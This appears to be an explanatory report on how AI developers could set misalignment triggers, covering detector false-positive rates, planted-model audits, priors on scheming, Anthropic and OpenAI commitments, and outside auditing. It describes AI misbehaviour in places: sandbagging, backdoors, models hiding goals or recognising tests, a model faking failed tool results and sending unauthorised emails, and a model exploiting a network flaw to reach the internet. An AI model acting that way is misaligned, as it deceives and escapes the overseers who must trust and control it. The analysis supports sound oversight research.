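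An AI investigator questioned each model, with various extra tools, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5 percent of runs succeeded. The best tool, which uses another AI model to write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that pushed the target's internal activity toward honesty, which reduced it to 22.3 percent. With that tool, models often claimed misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

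How a model was trained affected the investigator's success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group, which contained models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. The average was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which contained models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. The best tool overall succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest.

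Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these groups is most like a future frontier model. The choice of group could decide whether a posterior trigger fires. For example, a correct guess could count as a flag, with a hypothetical false-positive rate of 5 percent. With a 5 percent prior, a flag would then give a posterior of 35 percent if real misaligned models were like the easiest group, and 19 percent if they were like the hardest.

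The 5 percent false-positive rate in that calculation is assumed, because every AuditBench target has a planted behavior and so there are no benign models to measure it on. The investigator is also told to look for a planted behavior and has to make ten guesses, so it would make ten guesses about a benign model too. To measure a false-positive rate, researchers would have to add benign models and let the investigator conclude that there was nothing to find.

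### What planted models can stand in for

A planted model closely resembles the real threat when the danger is that an outsider has tampered with a model. An attacker who poisons training data does roughly what Microsoft's researchers did, so their result of 36 out of 41 is a direct but rough estimate for backdoors of that kind. Taylor and colleagues likewise say their sandbaggers represent the case where a malicious developer wants to fool evaluators.

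Planted models are much less certain to resemble models whose misalignment nobody intended, so detection rates measured on them could be too high or too low. Planted models may be easier to catch, because narrow training tends to leave a readable trace in a model's internal activity. They may also be harder to catch. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model without reasoning about it, whereas a model that had to work out when to sandbag might reveal that in its written reasoning.

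Good results on models with planted backdoors have already failed to carry over to harder ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a backdoor whose behavior they already knew, and their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected planted backdoor behavior with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case outscores a randomly chosen benign one more than 99 percent of the time. According to the paper, the same signature may not appear in a different family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 99 percent catches only about 83 percent of bad cases at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

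Planted models are good for comparing tools and finding how they fail. But a detector can't safely be ruled out because it fails on them. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could be perfect at finding strategic deception and still miss a trained reflex, since the two may have little in common inside the model.

### Where would a prior come from?

None of these experiments helps estimate the prior probability of misalignment. For example, two of the five models in the final sandbagging game were sandbaggers because the red team chose that number. The published estimates of the prior are based on arguments rather than measurements, and they mostly concern future models that scheme, meaning models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

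In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use ordinary methods to train AI systems that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. His main reason is that behaving well in training could serve a very wide range of goals, so training might easily produce one of them. But he also notes that scheming may not be a good way to gain power and that the extra reasoning it takes might hurt a model's performance in training.

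Others put the probability far lower. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023) argues that a model would probably understand what its trainers want before it had long-term goals of its own to protect. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), suggest 0.1 percent or less for scheming that emerges without anyone intending it. They reject the argument that the large number of possible goals leading to scheming makes it likely. The same reasoning, they say, wrongly predicts that neural networks will nearly always memorize their training data and fail on anything new.

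These estimates don't describe exactly the same event, but a developer looking for a prior would have to choose among them or make up its own. A score of 2.5 on the invented detector has a likelihood ratio of about 20, and the resulting posterior probability varies widely depending on which prior the developer uses.

| Prior | Posterior after a score of 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 87% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

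If developers promised to act at a 20 percent probability of misalignment, one that accepted Carlsmith's figure for its own model would have to act before running any test. Developers who accepted the other estimates wouldn't have to act even if their model got a test score that only 0.6 percent of benign models reach.

The evidence on today's models is mixed, and no one has derived an agreed estimate from it. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings, but they cite early signs that models can scheme.

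### Could anyone score these forecasts?

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against whether it rained, but a forecast about whether a model is scheming can probably be checked only if the model is caught. If researchers catch a model scheming, a 25 percent forecast will score better than a 1 percent one. If they never catch one, that doesn't show the 1 percent forecast was better, because a model that schemes well would also go undetected.

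Carlsmith's estimate is also limited to systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and that developers train with existing methods, so people would first have to agree on when a system meets both conditions.

To measure what share of models scheme, researchers would need a reliable way to tell whether each model does, and nobody has one yet. If they had one, they could test the higher estimates with fairly few models. When 25 percent of models scheme, the chance that 11 independent ones are all benign is about 4 percent. Casting the same doubt on an estimate of 1 percent would take 299 independent models, all benign, and models from one developer are far from independent.

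Forecasts about observable events are easier to score. Before each audit, a developer could record the probability that the auditors will find a particular kind of misbehavior, then compare it with what they find. It could also have its staff play regular auditing games with planted models and publish their Brier scores. This would show whether the people who estimate the posterior weigh evidence well, but not whether their prior for real misalignment is right.

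### Which inputs are measured, and which are judged

| Input | Best evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on a particular set of benign models | No alarms on 13 models for the backdoor scanner; none of three and then three of three in the sandbagging games | Measured, with wide margins |
| False-positive rate on the developer's next models | The same small sets | Extrapolated |
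| Detection rate for planted faults | 36 of 41 backdoors; average success of 22 to 51 percent across groups of AuditBench models | Measured, but depends heavily on the training method |
| Detection rate for misalignment that nobody intended | Planted models, and deception that models write down | Extrapolated |
| Prior | Arguments that give figures from 0.1 to 25 percent | Judged |

Testing more benign models would narrow the margins on the false-positive rate, but no amount of testing on planted models would supply a prior.

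## What do AI developers' published commitments depend on?

Most of the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI have published apply once a model is capable enough or has enough access. The company's leaders then decide, at their discretion, whether the evidence about the model's goals is good enough. They can do this without a false-positive rate or a prior, and none of the commitments in the table states either trigger in pure form. Developers can't yet measure everything that a posterior trigger needs, and even a false-positive rate is hard to determine.

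| Commitment | What sets it off | What follows | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Models are capable and trusted enough that sabotage is plausible | A public report on the risk | Discretion |
| Anthropic: new internal models | The company judges that a model's risk significantly exceeds that of earlier ones | A published analysis within 30 days | Discretion, but the closest to a posterior trigger |
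| Anthropic: delay when it is ahead | A highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong argument that the risk is contained | A delay, for as long as the lead lasts | Discretion |
| OpenAI: dangerous capabilities | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Discretion |
| OpenAI: proposed limits for the whole industry | A model predicts text better than an agreed limit | No further progress until monitoring improves | Plain limit on a score |

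### What Anthropic's policy asks for

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026. It has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which a model can reach without being misaligned or showing any sign of misalignment. To reach it, a model must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on its own and deceive, and people must rely on it heavily. Together these conditions must make it plausible that the model could, if it had that aim, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

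Once its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to issue regular risk reports covering their capabilities and behavior, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't carry out such sabotage. The argument could draw on limits to what models can access, tests of whether they can commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

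Until 2024, Anthropic relied more on tests chosen in advance. It then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. It said that preset tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These reasons are also a fair argument against a fixed-rate trigger, which works only if the developer has frozen the detector. A posterior trigger could use new kinds of evidence, but Anthropic hasn't set a probability at which it would have to act.

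Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has also required judgment. Under the policy's previous major version, Anthropic had to make a case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one.

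The current threshold for automated AI research is more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that the definition has been hard to apply. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models cross the threshold argue that those models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise "unlikely" to cause a catastrophe on their own. A posterior-probability trigger would have to replace "unlikely" with a number.

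### When Anthropic has to delay

The policy includes some commitments to delay, but they depend partly on other companies. Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it stops believing that it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until, as far as it can tell, its safety measures at least match theirs.

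The same evidence about the same model could therefore oblige Anthropic to delay in one month but not in the next, if a competitor caught up in between. A competitor's progress would make no difference under either trigger in its pure form. Anthropic justifies the condition by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace.

The commitment to delay when ahead also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to delay until it finds evidence of safety. A trigger requires the developer to act only if it finds evidence of misalignment. This difference matters most when the detector is weak.

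Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 5 percent, and a model passes a test that flags 1 percent of benign models and 37 percent of misaligned ones. The probability of misalignment falls only to about 3 percent. A developer that has promised to act at 20 percent can continue, but one that has promised to delay until the probability is below 1 percent has to wait. If the test caught 90 percent of misaligned models, a pass would lower the probability to about 0.5 percent, and both developers could continue. The second developer, which bears the burden of proof, therefore has a reason to build a better detector. The first could continue without one because the prior is already below 20 percent.

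Anthropic hasn't given a figure like 1 percent, so its leaders also have to decide how strong a "strong argument" must be.

### Bayes' rule in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, comes much closer to a posterior. It rates the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Much of the argument concerns whether the model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims pursued consistently across many situations. Anthropic's three main claims about such goals correspond roughly to the parts of Bayes' rule.

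**Models trained this way are unlikely to have such goals.** Anthropic calls this its "prior expectations". Earlier models had been widely used without clear warning signs, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor. Its training tasks also seemed too narrow to reward seeking power. To check this, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate nearly all the training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power or pursue broad goals in the world. None scored above 18. Anthropic's researchers had also struggled to produce a consistently misaligned model on purpose.

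**An assessment found no evidence of such goals.** Anthropic did find less serious problems. For example, the model sometimes sent emails without authorization and sometimes faked the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributed most of these problems to the model being too eager to finish a task.

**A model with such goals would probably have failed the assessment.** This is a claim about the likelihood ratio, since a clean result is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model could produce one too. When Anthropic told the model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job, it succeeded 18 percent of the time if a monitor could read its reasoning. A model that attempted this often would almost certainly be caught, but one that attempted it very rarely might not be. Anthropic had another test for rare sabotage, but the result was weak evidence because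 Anthropic couldn't get the model to perform well enough on it.

Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but concludes from them together that the chance of such goals is very low. It gives no numbers for the prior or the assessment's detection rate. If the prior were 5 percent and benign models always passed, a clean assessment would lower the probability to 0.5 percent with a 90 percent detection rate and to 2.6 percent with a 50 percent detection rate, and either might count as "very low".

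The first two claims also overlap. A lack of warning signs from earlier models and a clean assessment of the new one are each reassuring only if the models involved couldn't hide their goals. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a training process gives its models a dangerous goal. In a quarter of those cases, the models would hide it from every check. In the rest, wide use of the first model and an assessment of the next would each reveal it 90 percent of the time. A developer that treated the two checks as independent would calculate a posterior of about 0.6 percent after both came back clean, but the correct figure is 1.3 percent.

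Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it must not get caught and do nothing suspicious for months. The company thinks current models are very unlikely to become misaligned in that way without earlier failures that give warning. This may well be right, but the assessment can't test this judgment about how misalignment develops.

### How Anthropic tested its audits

The report also lists tests of the auditing methods on planted models, which are the closest thing in it to measured error rates.

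- Human investigators found and explained the hidden misalignment in a model that Anthropic had trained to make it hard to discover.
- An automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviors that researchers had prompted a model to show. One of the three it missed was a model quietly underperforming on research, which could pass for ordinary weakness.
- The automated audit rated four subtly misaligned models as less well aligned than the four ordinary models used for comparison.
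- A person working with an AI auditor caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones.

A test that raises no false alarms on two models could still have a false-positive rate as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Whether a trigger flags ordinary models also depends heavily on its threshold. People who briefly reviewed the results found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but they also found some concerning behavior in all four ordinary models, which Anthropic traced to how it had trained them. A trigger that fired on any concerning behavior would have flagged all eight.

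Anthropic says that what the reviewers found in the misaligned models would have prompted a "major investigation" if found in a production model. The company evidently has some idea of how much evidence it would act on. A written trigger would commit it to acting at that level before the evidence came in.

The planted models were also weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic hadn't repeated all the tests with its latest tools. It expects its current methods to work better, but more capable models may be harder to catch.

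### What a higher rating requires

Anthropic's July policy sets no probability at which the company must act, so it didn't have to restrict or pause anything solely because its misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August, a change Axios reported.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose misalignment risks significantly greater than any it has publicly analyzed. This works like a posterior trigger with no fixed level, because it depends on how far the new risk exceeds the old one. A company that let the risk rise in small steps might never have to publish under this rule, though it would still have to produce its regular risk reports every three to six months.

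If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and wants to go ahead partly because competitors' systems would be dangerous anyway, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. A high risk rating doesn't by itself require the company to pause.

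### OpenAI's capability levels and safety cases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also begins with capabilities. OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High capability level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

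Like Anthropic, OpenAI combines many kinds of evidence. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the inputs to a risk assessment include test results, outside research, expert advice, experience with other models and investigations of serious incidents. A posterior probability could combine all of these if someone estimated a likelihood ratio for each.

OpenAI has since moved toward requiring evidence of safety earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of organized argument from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was building toward safety cases and was still writing the framework.

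OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's precautions at each stage of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When its staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, adds that the safety-case process calls for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, even though this slows releases.

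"Stronger evidence" could mean a better detection rate, more benign models in the reference set or a lower posterior, and these aren't interchangeable.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something more like a numerical trigger on November 22. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

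Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and better models have lower perplexity. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50 percent for the right token.

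A limit on perplexity is based on how well a model predicts text, not on a false-positive rate or a posterior. An aligned model and a misaligned one could predict text equally well, so reaching the limit is no evidence about a model's goals. Pachocki is concerned that the tests will get worse as perplexity falls. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade and models to become more aware that someone is testing them.

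For a posterior trigger, this means a falling detection rate. Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 5 percent and a test flags 1 percent of benign models. If the test also flags 80 percent of misaligned models, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1 percent. If it flags only 20 percent of them, a pass lowers the probability only to about 4 percent. A limit on perplexity would stop developers before their tests became that weak, if they set it at the right level.

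Davidmanheim objects that companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −log p of 7,000. If the first splits the passage into 10,000 tokens and the second into 12,500, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56. A commitment to stop below 0.60 would then stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

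Another problem, raised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, and a limit based only on perplexity would have missed it.

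A plain limit could also apply to a test of misalignment itself. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that lies in more than half the scenarios of an honesty test. That 50 percent is a share of one model's answers. To find the limit's false-positive rate, the developer would have to run the test on many benign models and count how many exceeded the limit. To calculate a posterior probability, the developer would also need results from misaligned models and a prior.

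On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the proposal. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and they think the first threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One reason they gave for common standards was that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt it competitively.

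### What the companies did without a trigger

That pause followed an incident on September 20, when, according to IT之家, a model in training exploited a network configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a system that can cut off a model's further output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system makes the response faster, but someone still has to decide when to give the order.

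A fixed-rate trigger does not cover an unforeseen event like this escape. A posterior trigger could have covered it, but the likelihood ratio would have been hard to estimate, because a model without a hidden goal might also exploit a flaw to finish its task.

On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. A posterior trigger can allow for this balance through its action level. Holding back a more capable model forgoes more benefit, which raises the level, but the model could also do more damage if it were misaligned, which lowers it. If the forgone benefit and the potential damage both double, the level stays the same.

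On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's most recent delay, which did not follow an incident. The company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he attributed the decision to a "higher standard of safety". Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment. The reported reasons don't include a test score, probability or threshold from the company's policy, and that policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit.

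A detector couldn't have prompted this delay because the model didn't exist yet. Of the two triggers, only a posterior trigger could have required it, and only if the prior for the planned model already exceeded the action level. Amodei came close to promising something similar when he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He didn't say how unlikely safe AI would have to seem before Anthropic stopped.

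## Which trigger can an outsider check?

If Anthropic stopped believing that anyone could build AI safely, outsiders would have to rely on its own account of when that happened. A written trigger gives them more to check. An auditor can test a fixed-rate trigger by running the detector on benign models and counting the false alarms. With a posterior trigger, the auditor can examine how the developer arrived at a probability but can't observe whether the probability was right.

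### Counting false alarms

Suppose a developer has promised to suspend any model that reaches a threshold, and claims that at most 1 percent of benign models reach it. An auditor could check that claim in five steps.

1. The developer freezes the detector and the threshold and gives the auditor a copy.
2. The auditor collects benign models that the developer has never seen, so the developer can't have adjusted the detector to suit them.
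3. The auditor runs the detector once on each model and counts the alarms.
4. It calculates the highest false-positive rate that is compatible with this count at 95 percent confidence, and compares it with the cap.
5. It runs the same detector on the developer's own model. If the score reaches the threshold, it checks that the developer did what it promised.

Checking a 1 percent cap takes 299 benign models if none of them sets off an alarm, the same number as when the developer sets its own threshold. The auditor can allow a few alarms if it tests more models, which makes the audit fairer to a developer whose detector meets the cap.

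| Alarms allowed | Benign models needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |

In the smallest audit, a developer whose true false-positive rate is half of what it promised still fails 78 percent of the time. It could raise its threshold to pass more often, but it would then catch fewer misaligned models. On the invented detector, lowering the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the detection rate from 37 percent to 14 percent.

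The auditor could instead declare a breach only if there were too many alarms to attribute to chance. With 299 models and a 1 percent cap, that means seven or more. This rule is lenient because a developer with a true rate of 2 percent would pass about 60 percent of the time. Between one and six alarms would not show whether the developer kept its promise, so the commitment needs a rule for whether to treat that result as a breach.

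### Finding benign models to test

The auditor could use other companies' open models, but these may score differently from the developer's own, and a probe that reads one model's internal activity won't work unchanged on a model with a different internal structure. The auditor therefore needs versions of the developer's models. The obvious way to get hundreds of them is to fine-tune (further train) copies of one base model, each on a different harmless data set.

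Those fine-tunes may well be a fair sample if the promise covers only later fine-tunes of the same base model. If it also covers next year's base model, they are close to a single observation. Suppose one base model in 20 has a quirk that sets off the detector in every version of it. An auditor who tests 300 versions of one base model has a 95 percent chance of picking a base model without the quirk. The auditor could then report a false-positive rate below 1 percent, although the rate across base models is at least 5 percent.

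Weaker connections between models matter too. If the correlation between the models' alarms is just 0.01, 300 fine-tunes provide only about as much information as 75 independent models, by the formula Hossain and colleagues use for AI judges. If none of 75 independent models sets off an alarm, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.9 percent.

Someone also has to confirm that the models are benign. The auditor knows how it fine-tuned them, but not what the developer's training had already done to the base model. If the base model has a hidden goal, the fine-tunes may inherit it, and the auditor would then count correct alarms as false ones. This would raise the measured false-positive rate, giving the developer a reason to dispute the labels afterward. With two alarms on 500 models, the developer fails to confirm a 1 percent cap, but it passes if it can persuade the auditor that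 one of the two flagged models was misaligned. The auditor should therefore settle the labels before running the detector.

The count in an audit may also differ from the count in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often try to work out what a test is for. The models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so a behavioral detector might flag more benign models in an audit than in use. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could behave well until the test ends. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access (access to a model's internals). An auditor would also need this access to run a probe.

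### Checking a probability

Now suppose the developer has a posterior trigger and reports that its model scored 2.5 on the invented detector, that its prior was 5 percent, and that the posterior is therefore 51 percent. The auditor can repeat the arithmetic in a minute. The auditor can also look for results the developer left out, but that requires access to the company's records as well as the detector.

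Checking the likelihood ratio takes more work. The developer claims that a misaligned model is about 20 times as likely as a benign one to score 2.5. The auditor could run the detector on 300 benign models and 300 planted ones and count how many of each score between 2.4 and 2.6. If the developer is right, the auditor should find about 21 planted models and one benign model in that range. But finding one benign model is also compatible with a true average of nearly five, which would make the ratio about 4.4 and the posterior 19 percent. For a more precise ratio, the auditor would need thousands of benign models or an assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and even that ratio would apply only to planted models.

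The auditor can dispute the 5 percent prior but has no experiment that would settle the dispute. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 25 percent, so a developer could cite support for almost any figure in that range.

An outsider also can't test the 51 percent directly. Whether a long investigation later proves the model benign or misaligned, the developer can reply that 51 percent was the right figure given what it knew. Either reply might be correct, because a single yes-or-no outcome can't show that a probability near 50 percent was wrong.

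### Grading the developer's forecasts

A large set of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 20 percent probability happen about 20 percent of the time. An auditor could therefore collect all the posteriors a developer has stated and compare them with what investigators later found.

Calibration alone isn't enough, since a developer that gave every model the same average probability would be calibrated without telling anyone which models to worry about. An auditor can use a proper scoring rule instead. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one. If a developer believes the probability is p but states q, its expected penalty is

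p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so any misstatement raises the expected penalty. Other rules may look reasonable but lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a developer that believed the probability was 30 percent would minimize its expected penalty by stating zero.

Brier scoring gives a developer only a weak incentive to report honestly, though. If a developer believes the probability of misalignment is 30 percent but reports 15 percent to stay under a 20 percent trigger, its expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to about 0.23. It would probably accept that increase to avoid suspending its best model.

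Scoring forecasts also requires resolved cases, meaning models whose true status is known, and there are very few. Suppose a developer gives each of ten models a 1 percent probability of misalignment when the right figure is 10 percent. There is a 35 percent chance that all ten are benign, which would make the developer's forecasts look excellent. Smaller errors take far more cases to detect. If 2 percent of models are misaligned, an auditor would need to learn the true status of 765 independent models, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence against a forecast of 1 percent.

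Misaligned models that nobody catches also make low forecasts of misalignment look more accurate than they are. Grading the developer on planted models avoids this problem but does not test the developer's prior for real misalignment.

### A detector that never fires

A detector that never flags anything satisfies any cap on the false positive rate, so it would pass the count on 299 benign models, or on 299,000. A very high threshold has nearly the same effect. With its threshold set at 6, the invented detector would flag only about one benign model in a billion, but it would also flag only about one misaligned model in 32,000.

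The remedy is to also require a minimum detection rate. The auditor mixes planted models in with the benign ones, and the detector has to catch enough of them. This takes far fewer models than confirming a low false-positive rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector catches at least 30 percent of planted models, it must catch at least 10 out of 20. A detector with a true detection rate of 37 percent would catch that many only about one time in six, so the requirement should be well below the rate the developer expects to achieve, or the auditor should plant more models.

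The auditor should also choose the planted faults and keep them secret, because a developer that knows them in advance can build a detector for only those faults. The requirement would also be meaningless if the faults were easy to find. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes this criticism of two experiments that Anthropic had cited as evidence for its audits. Researchers had trained a model on fake documents about made-up biases in AI training, and auditors found out what was wrong with it. METR wasn't surprised, because the resulting behavior was broad, common and easy to set off. It thought the experiments showed little about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment.

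If a detector's score varies between runs, a developer could also evade the promise by running it five times and reporting the lowest score. A detector that catches 37 percent of misaligned models in one run would then catch fewer than 1 percent, assuming the runs are independent. To prevent this, the auditor can run the detector itself or require an automatic log of every run.

An outsider's ability to check the trigger doesn't help if the promised action is too vague. A developer that promised only to "investigate" could meet that commitment with an afternoon's work under either trigger, so the commitment should specify what an investigation includes and who can end it.

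### A convenient prior

A posterior trigger is even easier to get around. Suppose a developer has promised to act at a 50 percent probability of misalignment, and a detector flags its model with a likelihood ratio of 50. With a prior of 2 percent (odds of 1 to 49), the posterior is 50.5 percent and the developer has to act. With a prior of 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99), the posterior is 33.6 percent and the developer doesn't have to act.

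The developer can choose a prior that avoids the trigger. With a likelihood ratio of 50, any prior below 1/51, or 1.96 percent, keeps the posterior below 50 percent. No auditor could show that a prior of 1 percent was dishonest, and the people who chose it might sincerely have convinced themselves of it. The developer can also adjust the likelihood ratio. With a 2 percent prior, lowering the ratio from 50 to 48 gives a posterior of 49.5 percent.

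One remedy is for the developer to publish its prior and its assumed score distributions before it tests the model. For the invented detector, with a 2 percent prior and a 50 percent action level, the developer would have to act on any score of 2.95 or more, so the auditor would only have to check the score. Whether 2 percent was right would still be a matter of opinion, but critics could object before anyone knew which answer was convenient. A developer that chose 0.1 percent would have to defend that figure in public. Unforeseen evidence would still be a problem, as it is whenever the developer fixes its inputs in advance.

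A third party could set the prior instead. It wouldn't lose money if a release were delayed, which removes one motive for choosing a low figure but might make it too willing to choose a high one. It would also need to be independent. Companies currently choose their own evaluators, and experts raised this as a concern in the Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

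### What METR could confirm in 2025

Outside reviewers started with very little access. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone else what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks readers not to describe that work as an audit.

METR's 2025 review went much further. It covered a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage Anthropic's work or otherwise help cause a catastrophe. Over about two months, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training.

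Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. This correction matters for any detector that reads a model's reasoning, because a model penalized in training for revealing bad reasoning may have learned to leave it out.

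METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown, and those estimates helped rule out a large jump in ability. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but it couldn't publish the answers. A developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so.

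METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. It suspected that Opus 4 could hide misaligned goals, or recognize a test, without writing anything down. In terms of Bayes' rule, METR was arguing that Anthropic had overestimated how likely a misaligned model was to fail the assessment. METR said this "slightly reduced" its confidence but gave no figure.

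METR had no figure to check either. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the level of risk they saw and didn't claim to have met a preset level. METR agreed in its summary that the risk was "low" and in a later passage that it was "very low". By 2026 Anthropic was treating these as different ratings.

METR didn't measure a false-positive rate. It briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset of AI misbehavior, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviors in the dataset weren't close to the ones the monitors were meant to detect.

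### Access under Anthropic's policy

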